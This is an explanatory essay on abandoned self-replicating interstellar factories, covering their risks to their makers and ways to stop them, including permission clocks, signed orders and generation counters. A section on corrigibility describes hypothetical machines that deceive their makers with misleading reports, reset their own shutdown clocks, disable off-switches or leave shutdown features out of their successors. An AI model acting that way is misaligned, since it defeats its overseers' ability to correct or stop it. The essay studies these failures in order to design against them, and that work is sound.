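For the nearest stars, faster ships bring the earliest return forward less than one might expect, because construction takes 1,000 years whatever the ships' speed. But they cut the warning time to one-eleventh. If a factory works as intended for 5,000 years before something changes, the return is delayed by 5,000 years, though its makers may have forgotten the factory by then.

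### What would bring a probe back?

Probes normally explore outward. Wiley describes each probe sending its offspring into roughly the half of the sky that faces away from home. Nicholson and Forgan (2013) simulated probes that always chose a star no other probe had visited or was heading for, in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*. Neither rule would send a probe home, as long as the rule worked.

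The second rule depends on shared records. Nicholson and Forgan gave every simulated probe perfect, instant knowledge of all the others, which they admit is unrealistic. Without that knowledge, several probes could arrive at the same star and then follow the same path, since they would all choose the next star by the same rule. Nicholson and Forgan imagine thousands of probes arriving in an inhabited system within a short time, and its people mistaking this for an attack. Even with perfect knowledge, the simulated probes hindered each other, and the last few stars took much longer to explore than necessary.

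A factory that had lost its records might treat its makers' home star like any other nearby star. If each of its 1,000 daughter probes picked a target at random from the 15,000 stars within 100 light-years, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that at least one headed for home. If 100 factories near home did the same, six or seven probes would head there on average.

A factory could also have a good reason to send something back. Barlow's couriers carry software outward, but a designer could easily include the sensible precaution of sending one home for instructions after centuries without contact. If that courier could also build factories, the makers' own plan for lost contact would bring a self-replicating machine to their home system. A runaway factory that had used up its own asteroids might also send probes to all the nearest stars, including the one it came from.

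### What harm could they do?

The returning machines might compete with their makers for raw material. The main asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes. Starting from Freitas's 443-tonne seed, the machinery would need to double in mass about 52 times to convert the whole belt. That would take 26,000 years if it doubled every 500 years, but only 260 if it doubled every five. In the faster case, the machines would have used only a thousandth of the belt 50 years before they finished it, so people who waited for an obvious shortage would have very little time to act.

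Colonies at other stars would probably be in danger before the home world was. They might be closer to the runaway factory, and a settlement of a few thousand people could do little to stop machines from dismantling the asteroid that supplied its water.

The worst case is an attack. One tonne travelling at 10 per cent of the speed of light carries

½mv² = ½ × 1,000 kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules,

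or roughly 100 megatons of TNT. That is about twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb anyone has set off. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, the same tonne carries about one megaton. The makers' own probe could be a far bigger weapon. Without its fuel, Freitas's probe has a mass of around 640,000 tonnes, and at 12 per cent of the speed of light it would hit with about 100 million megatons, similar to common estimates for the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

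The machines would be very unlikely to reach and harm their makers' home by accident. If a probe with failed brakes crossed the inner solar system at a random point inside the Earth's orbit, its chance of hitting the Earth would be about one in 550 million, so the machines would have to aim. A factory might do so if it followed an obsolete order to destroy intruders, or if it had learned that messages from home interfered with its production.

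### One bad factory among many

In 2015 the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross described a deliberate version of this, which he wrote "only has to happen once". He imagined a civilisation of "griefers", a word for players who spoil online games for others, sending out a single self-replicating probe. The probe builds enormous lasers powered by whole stars and fires them at any planet that shows signs of technology.

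JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, extends the argument from alien griefers to our own descendants. Many independent colonies would be harder to destroy one at a time, but somebody at any of them might release such a machine. The risk grows with the number of colonies, as it does with the number of factories, and with time. If each colony had a one in a billion chance per century of releasing one (an invented figure), a million colonies would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one release within 1,000 centuries. Over a long enough time the chance approaches certainty. An abandoned factory adds to this risk because it acts independently of home, even though nobody at the factory wishes anyone harm.

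The philosopher Toby Ord replied with a simple model that includes both effects. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying only itself, and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that failed. For a small number of planets n, the chance per century of losing everything is then approximately

0.1ⁿ + n ÷ 1,000,000.

| Planets | All fail separately | One destroys them all | Total |
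|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 1 in a million | about 10 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 2 in a million | about 1 per cent |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | about 7 in a million |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63 per cent | 63 per cent |

The safest number in this example is about six. Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, and the 63 per cent applies only to disasters that nobody can defend against. He suggests, among other things, making most settlements incapable of causing a galactic disaster, for example by putting only energy-collecting robots there and no people. But this would be safe only if the robots stayed under control, and an abandoned factory is a settlement of this kind.

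JordanStone guesses that self-replicating machines would have a 75 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation if someone released them. Several readers thought this was far too high. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Stross's probes kill civilisations before they become advanced, whereas an advanced civilisation could watch for weapons and destroy them before they became a threat. Another reader, Buck, expected artificial intelligences to travel with the settlers and enforce the law. That might work where people live, but at an abandoned factory nobody would be supervising the enforcer.

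Whether one bad factory is enough to destroy everyone depends mostly on how well a star system can defend itself.

### Could the home system defend itself?

JordanStone originally thought attackers would always win in the end, and could not think of a defence against a probe that studied its target's defences and redesigned itself to beat them, but conceded that this was a minority view. In a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, JordanStone leans towards the view that basic physics favours defenders, and calls self-replicating craft potentially easy to stop unless they are left to grow in uninhabited space, as an abandoned factory would have been.

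The makers would still have big advantages. A probe that comes to build a factory has to slow down and land, and Freitas's seed would then need 500 years to grow into one. An industrial civilisation that noticed the seed in that time could probably break it up. Reinforcements would take at least a century to arrive, even if they came from 10 light-years away at 10 per cent of the speed of light, while the makers could replace their losses locally.

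The home economy might also have grown. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 150,000 times larger after 1,200 years, unless physical limits stopped it first. At 0.1 per cent, it would be only 3.3 times larger. After a collapse, it might be smaller than when the probes left.

The factory could put a whole star system's resources into a single project. A 1,000-tonne missile at 10 per cent of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, about three-quarters of the energy that humanity now uses in a year. The Sun gives off that much in about a millionth of a second. At the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, collectors with a little over twice the area of the Earth's disc would catch a billionth of the star's light. With no losses, that would be enough energy to launch one such missile every 20 minutes. A factory that followed Barlow's plan would never build anything like this, but a runaway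 one might within a few thousand years.

Finnveden argues that attacks from far away are hard to aim. They must concentrate a lot of energy on a small spot, and the target can dodge by moving unpredictably. This is a good defence for ships and perhaps for artificial habitats, but not for a planet, because an attacker can calculate its position centuries ahead.

A planet could use the missile's speed against it. The follow-up post suggests surrounding star systems with massive debris fields. If a missile at 10 per cent of the speed of light hit a one-gram pebble, the collision would release as much energy as about 100 tonnes of TNT. But the debris would have to cover every direction of approach, and a probe that had already slowed down might steer through it. The post also says that spending 90 per cent of a system's resources on defence would be wasteful.

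The makers' safety would depend on someone keeping watch. A missile at that speed would take about 42 hours to travel from Neptune's distance to the Sun, so makers who missed the launch might have less than two days' warning. Firing a laser would give no warning, because the beam would arrive at the same moment as the first sign of it. The makers could still notice the factory's star slowly dimming while the machines built the collectors, but only if they still had astronomers.

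Aviel Parrack, another of JordanStone's readers, notes that if star systems are easy to defend, a civilisation that has turned out horribly is safe in its own system too. The same would be true of a factory. Makers who could shoot down everything it sent might still be unable to destroy the factory, and would have to keep shooting for as long as it kept launching.

### Would runaway machines destroy one another?

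The makers could hope that the machines would solve the problem by preying on one another. Chyba and Hand (2005), in *Astrobiology*, raised this possibility while criticising forecasts of galactic colonisation for "a faith in exponential reproduction" and for ignoring ecology. They did not estimate how much predators would slow the probes' spread, because they saw no way to choose a model's parameters with any confidence.

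Wiley doubted that predators could catch prey flying outward. He adds that even a predator that stopped less often to reproduce could overtake the prey in only one direction. He pictures the original probes as a disc growing outward from home, and the descendants of a mutant predator as a second disc that starts later and stays smaller. Predators that arise east of home can't stop probes already heading west, though they may leave a "shadow" of unexplored stars behind them to the east. To enclose the whole expansion, predators would have to arise independently in many places around it.

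His objection is about the frontier, but the makers live at the centre. Wiley allows that predators might spread back into the region the probes have already settled, and Nicholson and Forgan add that explorers left in explored systems would be exposed to them. With Barlow's speeds and replication time, predators that arose 100 light-years out could reach home 11,000 years later, when the front would be 200 light-years out. The predators might clear out some of the abandoned factories near home, but those factories would also give dangerous machines a reason to travel inward, which the original explorers didn't have.

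Duncan Forgan, who had worked on the slingshot simulations, tested predation in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*. He scattered 500 stars through the part of the galaxy thought most suitable for life and linked neighbouring ones into a network. At each star, the prey x and the predators y follow

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K) − bxy − outflow + inflow

dy/dt = cxy − dy − outflow + inflow.

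The letters a to d mean the same as in the simpler predator-prey equations. K is the number of prey that a star could support with no predators. The outflow from one star becomes the inflow at its neighbours after a delay for the flight. Forgan started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one star and left the others empty.

When many probes moved between the stars, the predator and prey populations rose and fell in cycles of about 9 million years, and the swings soon died down. With a millionth of that flow, the populations at each star at first followed their own course, depending on the neighbouring stars. The network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, with about the same totals as before. When the prey bred faster at some stars than at others, the numbers kept oscillating instead of settling. Large numbers of prey survived in every version.

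Forgan's figures for a single isolated star show that predators would do little to help the makers. Without predators, the star would support 20,000 prey. With them, the equilibrium is x = d/c, or 1,000 prey, alongside about 430 predators. The prey population is 95 per cent smaller, but more than 1,400 machines remain at the star, including the predators. Forgan chose the numbers for illustration and assumed that the raw material never ran out. If it ran out quickly, the population could fall, but he thinks a typical system has enough debris to last far longer than his model needs.

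His predators also starve when they run out of prey, as foxes would without rabbits. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think this is unrealistic. A mutant that has stopped recognising other probes as its own kind, and treats them as scrap metal, can presumably still mine asteroids. They add a term r for how fast predators multiply from ordinary raw material, and a small term m for prey that mutate into predators:

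dx/dt = ax − bxy − mx

dy/dt = cxy − dy + ry + mx.

The prey decline whenever y is greater than (a − m)/b. In the earlier model, the predators would then run short of prey, and the prey would recover. Here the predators keep multiplying without prey as long as r is greater than d, so y stays above the threshold and the prey die out. The predators then multiply almost as fast as the originals would have. The result is the same if the mutation happens only once (m = 0).

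Because this model leaves out distance, it doesn't address Wiley's point that predators may never catch the front, and the extinction it predicts is more believable within one star system than across the galaxy. But it removes the main reason to expect predators to keep the total down. Chen and colleagues expect new predators to replace the old ones repeatedly while the overall number still grows exponentially.

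Predation therefore does not reliably protect the makers, and it could increase the danger to them. Forgan suggests that consuming another probe is likely to be the most energy-efficient way to build a copy, because the other probe's metal is already mined and refined. A predator that returned to the makers' home system would find more refined metal in their ships, mines and cities than at any abandoned factory.

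## How could production be stopped after contact is lost?

The obvious way to stop a factory is to send it an order to stop production. The NASA team that designed a lunar factory in 1980 thought this would be easy. The team's *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) proposes a signal on a special radio channel that would cut the main power line of one factory, a group of factories or all of them. One switch can turn off everything in a factory because a factory produces its power centrally, unlike an animal, which produces energy in every cell.

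A stop signal from Earth would reach a factory on the Moon in just over a second. If the factory is light-years away, the signal would take years, but a bigger problem is that nobody might be able to send it, because the makers have died out or lost the transmitter or the code. A factory that stops only when ordered to would then run until it breaks.

The factory could be designed to stop unless its makers periodically tell it to continue, so losing contact would end production. A dead man's handle on a train works the same way, applying the brakes when the driver lets go. A limit built in before launch, such as the cap on copying that Ellery describes in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, also needs no message from the makers.

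### Barlow's silence rule

Barlow proposes that his probes stop if humanity dies out or loses interest in them. Every 100 years, the colonies nearest Earth (the factories at the first 10 to 100 stars) would ask, "Shall we continue?" If they received no yes for 1,000 years, they would mothball the project and send out an order to build no more probes, which each factory would pass on to the ones it had founded.

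Only the nearest colonies need permission under this rule. Factories further out still depend on a stop order, but machines send it, so no one on Earth has to be alive.

The order travels at the speed of light, c, while the exploration front moves at a speed v of about 0.9 per cent of that. If the front is a distance D away when the order leaves, the order catches it after

t = D ÷ (c − v).

An order to stop production would take about 1,009 years to catch a front of probes 1,000 light-years away, and the front would advance about 9 light-years in that time. If the front is 1,000 light-years out when the makers fall silent, and the order is sent only after a 1,000-year wait, it catches the front about 2,018 years after the silence begins. By then the front has advanced 18 light-years, less than a fifth of one full-length hop.

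The wait matters more near the makers' home, because it is as long as Barlow's replication time. Suppose the makers' last approval arrives just as probes land at the 50 nearest stars. Each probe then has time to build a complete factory and launch daughter probes as the wait ends. If each launches 1,000, the lower end of Barlow's range, 50,000 probes would leave, more than three for every star within 100 light-years. A 500-year wait would stop the work when the factories were half built.

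The questions might also remind people that the machines exist. If 50 colonies each sent a question once a century, at staggered times, Earth would receive one about every two years. Descendants of people who survived a collapse might detect one, though they would still have to work out what it meant and how to answer.

### How long should the factories wait?

If the wait is too short, a temporary interruption shuts down a project that the makers still want. If it is too long, the factories go on launching probes for centuries after the makers have gone. The table assumes that interruptions last 300 years on average and that the chance of one outlasting a wait of W years is

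e^(−W/300).

It also assumes that 50 finished factories each launch one probe every ten years. All these figures are invented.

| Wait | Unanswered questions | Chance that an interruption causes a false shutdown | Probes launched during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 | 72 per cent | 500 |
| 300 years | 3 | 37 per cent | 1,500 |
| 1,000 years | 10 | 4 per cent | 5,000 |
| 3,000 years | 30 | 0.005 per cent | 15,000 |

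A mistaken shutdown does less harm if the factory leaves its receiver on and can resume when a late approval arrives. One of Barlow's full-length generations takes 11,000 years, so a pause of 300 years would delay it by less than 3 per cent. The makers could therefore have the factories suspend launches after two or three unanswered requests for approval, but wait much longer before doing anything irreversible. Settlement machines would need an exception for life-support equipment, because a broken transmitter on Earth could otherwise cut off a colony's air.

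Makers who feared a false shutdown might build a transmitter that, every century, automatically sent the machines permission to continue. It could keep transmitting after its makers had died, and the machines would never stop. To prevent this, permission would have to depend on something people did each time, such as reading the factories' latest reports and signing the reply.

### Orders that never arrive

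Barlow's stop order has to pass from factory to factory, so a broken relay could prevent it from reaching the factories beyond. Those factories and their descendants would keep building unless neighbouring factories sent the order by another route.

The makers could instead have each factory pass permission outward and keep its own 1,000-year clock. If every link works, this stops the machines no later than Barlow's rule does. Suppose Earth sends its last permission in year 0 to a factory 500 light-years away, with a first colony 20 light-years out on the same line. Under Barlow's rule, the permission reaches the colony in year 20, the colony's 1,000-year wait ends in year 1,020, and its stop order reaches the factory in year 1,500. If the colony relays the permission instead, the factory receives it in year 500 and its own clock also runs out in year 1,500.

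When a link breaks permanently, though, the factories beyond it never receive Barlow's stop order and keep producing, whereas factories that need permission to continue would stop. Requiring permission makes false shutdowns more likely, but a relay would have to be out of action for 1,000 years to cause one, and factories could reduce the risk by accepting permission from any neighbour.

A radio order to stop can catch up with a probe in flight. If the probe is travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light and is 50 light-years from its parent when the order is sent, the order reaches it in about 50.5 years. But the probe might have switched off its receiver to save power during a flight of up to 10,000 years. A safer probe would request its parent's permission on arrival, before building anything. At a distance of 100 light-years, the request and answer take 200 years, which adds less than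 2 per cent to the length of a generation. If the parent has shut down, the probe gets no answer and doesn't build.

A daughter probe also has to inherit the date of the last permission. If its clock started from zero when it landed, it would have 1,000 years to act, exactly long enough to build a factory and launch daughters of its own. Their clocks would also start from zero, so the lineage could spread indefinitely without new permission.

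Factories stop when their permission runs out, unless a broken clock keeps them from detecting that it has. Even if clocks rarely fail, at least one of thousands of factories could keep running. Giving each factory several clocks, any one of which could stop production, would make this much less likely.

For machines that no longer respond to messages, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* suggests building predators, either to attack one kind of machine or to take apart any foreign machine they meet. According to the paper, a steadily growing supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if they destroyed machines much faster than the machines replicated. The predators would need to start early. A thousand factories that double in number every 500 years add about 1.4 a year, so predators that destroyed two a year would shrink the population. Ten thousand factories would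 add about 14 a year, and the same predators couldn't keep up. The makers would also have to control the predators, and they couldn't send any after losing the ability to launch them.

### Forged and corrupted messages

The NASA team warned that somebody might inject false signals into a self-replicating system and asked how the machines should recognise them, but did not answer the question. Digital signatures are a partial answer, as they are for software updates. If the makers alone could sign approvals, a relay whose goals had drifted could block an approval but couldn't forge one.

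Each message approving further production would also need a date or serial number. Otherwise, someone could record a genuine approval in year 300 and replay it in year 3,000.

Forged messages could stop a project that the makers still wanted, or keep it going after they had gone. Makers who mainly feared runaway replication might require stronger proof for permission to continue than for an order to stop. But if stop orders were too easy to forge, a rival could shut down every factory with one message.

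If random noise changes one bit of a signed message, the message fails the signature check and the factory ignores it. A factory that needs regular permission to keep producing then waits for the next message, and shuts down if none gets through. But if the factory is designed to run until it receives a stop order, and that order is corrupted, production continues.

If the makers lose the secret key that signs their orders, they can no longer stop factories that run until ordered to stop, while factories that need permission to continue will shut down, even if the makers didn't want them to. A stolen key is worse, because the thief could keep authorizing production. A signature scheme that is secure at launch might also be easy to break after a thousand years of progress in mathematics. The makers could send the factories a better scheme, but only if the factories accepted software updates,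 which carry their own risks.

### Can people always pull the plug?

The NASA team noted that many people who distrusted computers were comforted by the thought that they could always unplug them. The team doubted this, partly because people may come to depend on a machine so heavily that they can't do without it. It asked whether anyone could "unplug" the US Social Security Administration. Colonists who got their air and water from an abandoned factory would have the same problem.

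A capable machine might also learn to prevent people from switching it off. The team asked whether engineers could build in a mechanism that let an outsider interrupt the machine but that the machine could never get round by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. It then turned the question about and asked for the simplest machine that could find and defeat such a mechanism. It reached no firm conclusion, but thought the machine would need at least four abilities:

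- forming new concepts
- inspecting itself
- writing its own programs
- rebuilding or rewiring itself, especially if the "plug" is a piece of hardware

A machine that lacked even one of these four probably couldn't work out how to prevent its own deactivation. The team didn't know whether having all four would be enough.

A self-replicating factory can probably already inspect and rebuild itself, because it has to do both to make repairs. The team also expected that a machine able to reproduce in unfamiliar surroundings would need some ability to reprogram itself. Permanently wired rules might not hold, since a machine that understood its own parts well enough to repair them could rewire them. Leaving the rules out of the machine's stored description wouldn't necessarily help either, because the computer scientist Richard Laing had shown that a machine could in principle reproduce by examining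 its own body, with almost no prior knowledge of how it was built.

This supports Barlow's suggestion of limiting the probes' intelligence, because a factory that can replace a worn circuit board but has no concept of being switched off cannot plan to prevent it.

Designers could also separate the stopping mechanism from the intelligent part of the machine. In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982), the NASA engineer Georg von Tiesenhausen describes three levels of control. An automatic system runs the factory's internal functions, a second system responds to the surroundings with stored programs, and an optional intelligent system handles new problems. He would block the intelligent system's access to the automatic one so that it couldn't interfere with vital functions. If the permission clock were in the automatic system, the intelligent system couldn't alter it by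 software, but it might still send a robot to cut the wire. He left open how, and at what points, people should be able to intervene.

### Machines with a reason not to stop

A machine that could disable its clock would still need a reason to do so, such as an order to launch as many probes as possible. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. A corrigible machine wouldn't deceive its creators, would repair broken safety devices or at least report them, and would make any new machines it built corrigible too.

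The paper studies an idealised agent with a shutdown button. The agent values outcomes by one measure, U_N, during normal work and by another, U_S, once somebody presses the button. If shutting down is worth too little to the agent, it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. In a factory that needs permission to continue, a long enough silence has the same effect as pressing the button, so the factory might send home misleading reports to get its permission renewed, or set back its own clock to delay the shutdown. If shutting down is worth too much, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

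Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception doesn't solve this, because the agent then has a reason to look for tricks that the penalties don't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for such tricks.

They examine a method called utility indifference, which tries to make the agent equally satisfied whether or not anyone presses the button. For each action a that the agent can take beforehand, it adds a correction f(a) to the value of shutting down:

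f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E means the expected value. The correction replaces the value the agent expects from shutting down with the value it would have expected from carrying on. The agent shuts down when told to, and it won't give up anything to change the chance that the shutdown button will be pressed.

But the agent also won't spend any effort to make sure that its successors shut down. In the paper's example, an agent writes software for heavy construction machinery. If making the machinery obey the shutdown signal takes even a little extra effort, the agent leaves that feature out.

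The same calculation can be done for a factory, using invented numbers. The factory has enough metal for 1,000 probes with permission clocks or 1,001 without. Each probe is worth 1 point in normal work. The shutdown measure adds 500 points if all the probes can stop and none otherwise.

| | U_N if work continues | U_S if it shuts down | Correction | Total if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 probes with clocks | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
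| 1,001 probes without clocks | 1,001 | 0 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

The factory leaves out the clocks so it can build one more probe. Increasing the 500 points to a million would make no difference, because the correction would cancel them. This flaw would be disastrous in a lineage of probes, because the first factory's descendants would keep running after it stopped.

Utility indifference can also make an agent act as if it could avoid bad luck by shutting down. In the paper's example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button after tails, the expected value rises to 10, because the button stays unpressed only after heads. A factory might similarly plan to wreck its receiver whenever mining went badly.

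Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They also noted that it is hard to say how much effort a machine should put into making its successors obey. If it had to ensure this no matter how much effort it took, it might use up its resources checking the same thing repeatedly.

These problems don't apply to every factory. According to the paper, a simple machine can easily be made to shut down at the press of a button, but this becomes difficult once a machine can consider ways to avoid it. For Barlow's narrow factories, the clock would be one more part to copy correctly. A settlement machine clever enough to raise children and terraform a planet would be much harder to trust.

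*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a machine the goal of being shut down. If the machine escaped human control and could reach its own off-switch, it would turn itself off. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a machine might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem isn't very serious. An abandoned factory with this goal might have a reason to go home and find its makers if only they could switch it off. A timer that switched it off after a long period without contact would remove that reason.

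### Mothballing or dismantling?

Barlow would halt production but leave the factories intact, so they could restart by accident. If there were 10,000 of them, and each had a one in a million chance of restarting in any year, one would restart every century on average. The restarted factory's clock would still have to show that its permission to produce had expired. If a power failure had reset the clock to zero, the factory would have permission for another 1,000 years, enough for a full production cycle. To be safe, a restarted factory should do nothing until it receives new permission.

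A dismantled factory can't restart, but dismantling one is a large industrial operation. Soares and colleagues discuss what it would mean to shut down a machine halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building apart would keep part of the machine active for hours or days. Freitas's factory takes 500 years to build, so dismantling it might take centuries. Robots would work unsupervised throughout, and something would have to disable the last of them.

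A factory that depends on chips brought from home might be able to stop production without dismantling everything. It could destroy its spare chips and the ones in its machines, and it would never run again unless someone brought more. This works best for a factory with incomplete closure, meaning one that can't make all its own parts. If a factory can make them all, any working remnant might rebuild the rest.

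Von Tiesenhausen suggests that once a factory had made enough copies, it could dismantle only its reproductive machinery and use the parts for ordinary production. He proposes this for efficiency rather than safety, and adds that the factory could convert some of its production plant if it needed to reproduce again. The change would therefore be easy to reverse, by mistake or on purpose. Deleting only the software for reproduction would be an even weaker safeguard. The NASA team imagined companies selling infertile "mule" factories, and expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that restored their fertility. An abandoned factory could get the missing software from a neighbour by radio.

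Dismantling also prevents legitimate later use. Colonists who arrived 300 years late would find scrap instead of the home they expected, and makers who recovered from a collapse would have to start again. The NASA team thought a machine that could no longer reproduce could still stockpile refined material for people who came later, or relay messages between stars.

The stop order itself depends on those relays. If a factory takes itself apart as soon as it receives the order, the factories beyond it might never receive it. Before dismantling its transmitter, each factory would have to pass the order on and wait for an acknowledgement, which takes 200 years over a full-length hop.

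## What limits could be built into the machines before launch?

The simplest limit that needs no message from the makers is a cap on how many generations of copies the machines can make. In 2022 Ellery proposed a way to build one, based on how human cells count their own divisions.

### A tail that shortens with every copy

Human chromosomes end in telomeres, stretches of DNA that repeat the same six letters and carry no instructions. A cell can't copy the very end of the strand, so its telomeres lose 50 to 200 letters each time it divides. When they become too short, the cell stops dividing. This usually happens after about 50 divisions, which biologists call the Hayflick limit.

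Ellery would store a machine's instructions in magnetic core memory, a grid of tiny magnetic rings with wires running through them. Each ring is one memory cell and holds one bit. The Apollo spacecraft used this kind of memory, which withstands radiation better than chips do. At the start of the instructions he would add a tail of blank rings, one for each round of copying that the makers allow. A round has four stages:

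1. The machine removes one ring from its own tail.
2. A second counter controls how many daughters it will build in this round, normally two.
3. The machine assembles a blank memory for each daughter, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. It copies its instructions into the blank memory.

The machine has to shorten its own tail because it still exists after copying itself, whereas a dividing cell turns into its two daughters. If the machine shortened only its copies' tails, it could go on building copies forever.

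In the simplest version, each machine builds one daughter per round. A machine with three rings becomes two machines with two rings each, then four with one, then eight with none. A tail of C rings therefore allows 2^C machines. If each machine builds two daughters per round, the total is 3^C. For the Moon, Ellery calculates that 13 rounds with two daughters per machine would produce about 1.5 million machines, while reaching that number with one daughter per round would take 20 or 21 rounds.

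Ellery prefers removing a ring to changing a stored number because it is more robust. A flipped bit that could raise a stored limit can't put back a missing ring. But core memory is bulky. A cubic metre of it held about a million bits in the 1960s, and at that density the 10¹² bits assumed earlier for a probe's instructions would fill a cube 100 metres on each side. Newer manufacturing methods might shrink the memory, though he says this is conjectural.

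He described the mechanism slightly differently to Universe Today. In that version, the copier starts one position later each time, so every copy lacks the first position of the one before. Once the blank tail is gone, the next copy loses a real instruction. A machine missing one bit might still work, so the makers would also need a checksum to ensure that copying stopped there.

### How the counter could fail

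Ellery found that building two daughters per round creates a weakness. A machine that builds one daughter per round loses a ring for each, so it can't build more daughters than it has rings. A machine that builds two loses one ring for both and relies on the second counter to stop it after the second daughter. If that counter sticks, the machine can keep building daughters without losing another ring.

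For example, a healthy machine with three rings leads to a population of 27, including itself. If a fault made it and all its descendants build 100 daughters per round, the population would be 101³, or about a million. If the counter never ended the first round, the number of daughters would have no limit.

Ellery compares this failure to cancer. Most healthy body cells can't rebuild their telomeres, but 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours have active telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds them. The comparison is loose, because a stuck counter doesn't lengthen the tail. A factory that added new rings to its tail would be a closer parallel. This could happen, because a factory that repairs its own memory must be able to make rings. Some tumours lengthen their telomeres without telomerase, and others can switch to this method when treatment blocks the enzyme. Designers who blocked one way round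 the limit might similarly leave another open.

Repairs could also provide a loophole. Over thousands of years, a factory may replace all its parts. If replacing parts counted as copying, the tail would run out and the factory would eventually break down. If it didn't count, the factory could make a full set of spare parts and assemble them into a second factory. Removing a ring whenever the factory copies its instructions would help, but it also has to copy them when it replaces worn-out memory, so some repairs would still shorten the tail.

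Ellery and Eiben give the generation limit as an example of a function so important to safety that it should have several backups. Suppose a factory has three generation counters, each able to stop it alone and each with a one in a thousand chance of sticking. If the failures are independent, all three stick in one factory out of a billion. Barlow's plan involves about 400 billion factories, so around 400 would have no working counter.

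A factory might also bypass its counter. Freitas and Merkle helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, safety rules for molecular nanotechnology. The guidelines recommend running the control signals throughout a device, so that no part can work on its own. In a factory, removing the counter would then also cut the signals to the machines that build daughters. The guidelines also recommend encrypting the design so that any copying error turns it into nonsense instead of a slightly different design. Neither measure would help if the counter stuck in the position that allows building.

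As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in the machine's memory, to be triggered if the machine starts a third daughter in one round. The virus would overwrite the stored settings of the neural networks that control the machine. It could set every connection to zero, so that the factory's printer would make circuits with no working connections, but metal whiskers might grow across the gaps. Ellery's alternative is settings that make each network output its own connection strengths, which ruins it for other tasks. The virus would need a separate way to count daughters, because a stuck counter might never trigger it. Robots with circuits printed before the virus was triggered might keep working.

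Built-in limits on reproduction have a mixed record in living things. Researchers developed "terminator" technology to stop genetically modified crops from spreading their genes to nearby fields, but Freitas and Merkle report that it has had only limited success.

### Why a generation limit doesn't limit numbers

Barlow suggests building limits on generations and on the number of probes per factory deep into the software. His plan needs about 1,000 generations to explore the galaxy. If each factory built just two daughters and then stopped, the thousandth generation would contain

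2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ factories.

The galaxy has only about 4 × 10¹¹ stars. The machines would run out of stars and metal long before they reached the generation limit, so the limit wouldn't protect either.

Allowing fewer generations would reduce the number of factories, but also the distance the probes could travel. If each factory built two daughters, the 38th generation would contain about 275 billion factories, fewer than the number of stars in the galaxy. But in hops of 100 light-years, the probes could travel at most 3,800 light-years from their starting point. At the density of stars near Earth, a sphere of that radius would contain about 820 million stars, so there would be more than 300 factories for each star.

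Ellery's figure of 24 generations for colonising the galaxy has the opposite problem. That many generations would produce roughly enough machines for every star, but crossing 100,000 light-years in 24 hops would require hops averaging more than 4,000 light-years. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a hop that long would take over 400,000 years.

A generation limit also protects the makers least near their home. The factories closest to home belong to the first generation, so under a limit of 1,000 generations they would have 999 left. One of them could malfunction and produce an enormous number of descendants without exceeding the limit. The makers couldn't give all the nearby probes low limits, because the probes that explore the rest of the galaxy descend from them.

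### Limiting daughters and territory

To limit the total number of factories, the makers have to limit both generations and daughters. Freitas and Merkle describe two analyses from 1980 that did this. In one version, each machine makes h daughters in a single brood and then stops copying. After G generations, the total number of machines is

1 + h + h² + … + h^G.

| Daughters per factory | Total after 10 generations | After 20 generations | After 1,000 generations |
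|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 21 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 2,047 | about 2.1 million | about 2 × 10³⁰¹ |
| 10 | about 11 billion | about 10²⁰ | about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

The total number of probes stays low over 1,000 generations only if each factory is limited to building one daughter probe, but then a single failure ends the lineage. If each probe had a 90 per cent chance of reaching its star and founding a factory, the lineage would make an average of nine successful hops before it failed.

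For a line of factories to last, each factory must produce more than one working successor on average. But if the average is above about 1.03, the thousandth generation will have more factories than there are stars. The makers couldn't set a limit on copying that precisely, because they wouldn't know how many of the copies would fail.

A factory could be designed to replace only daughters that fail, but a healthy daughter with a broken radio would look like a failure, and the parent would build another. A factory limited to a fixed number of daughters could exceed that limit if it replaced a worn-out counter with a new one set to zero.

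A better way to limit the total is to allow only one factory per territory, which could be a single star or a group of stars. The number of factories then can't exceed the number of territories, however many generations there are. Barlow's neighbouring factories already coordinate their exploration. His "branch nodes" send out probes, while his "end nodes" build a factory and explore their own system but send none. The makers could also mark their home system as occupied, so that no probe would build a factory there.

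This rule works only if the machines can detect which territories are occupied. A territory whose factory has gone silent may look empty, and Barlow would send extra probes to regions that remained unexplored. Each new arrival could search for an existing factory before building, but it might miss a dormant one buried in a moon. Two probes might arrive at about the same time and both start building, and probes from a rival mission might not follow the rule.

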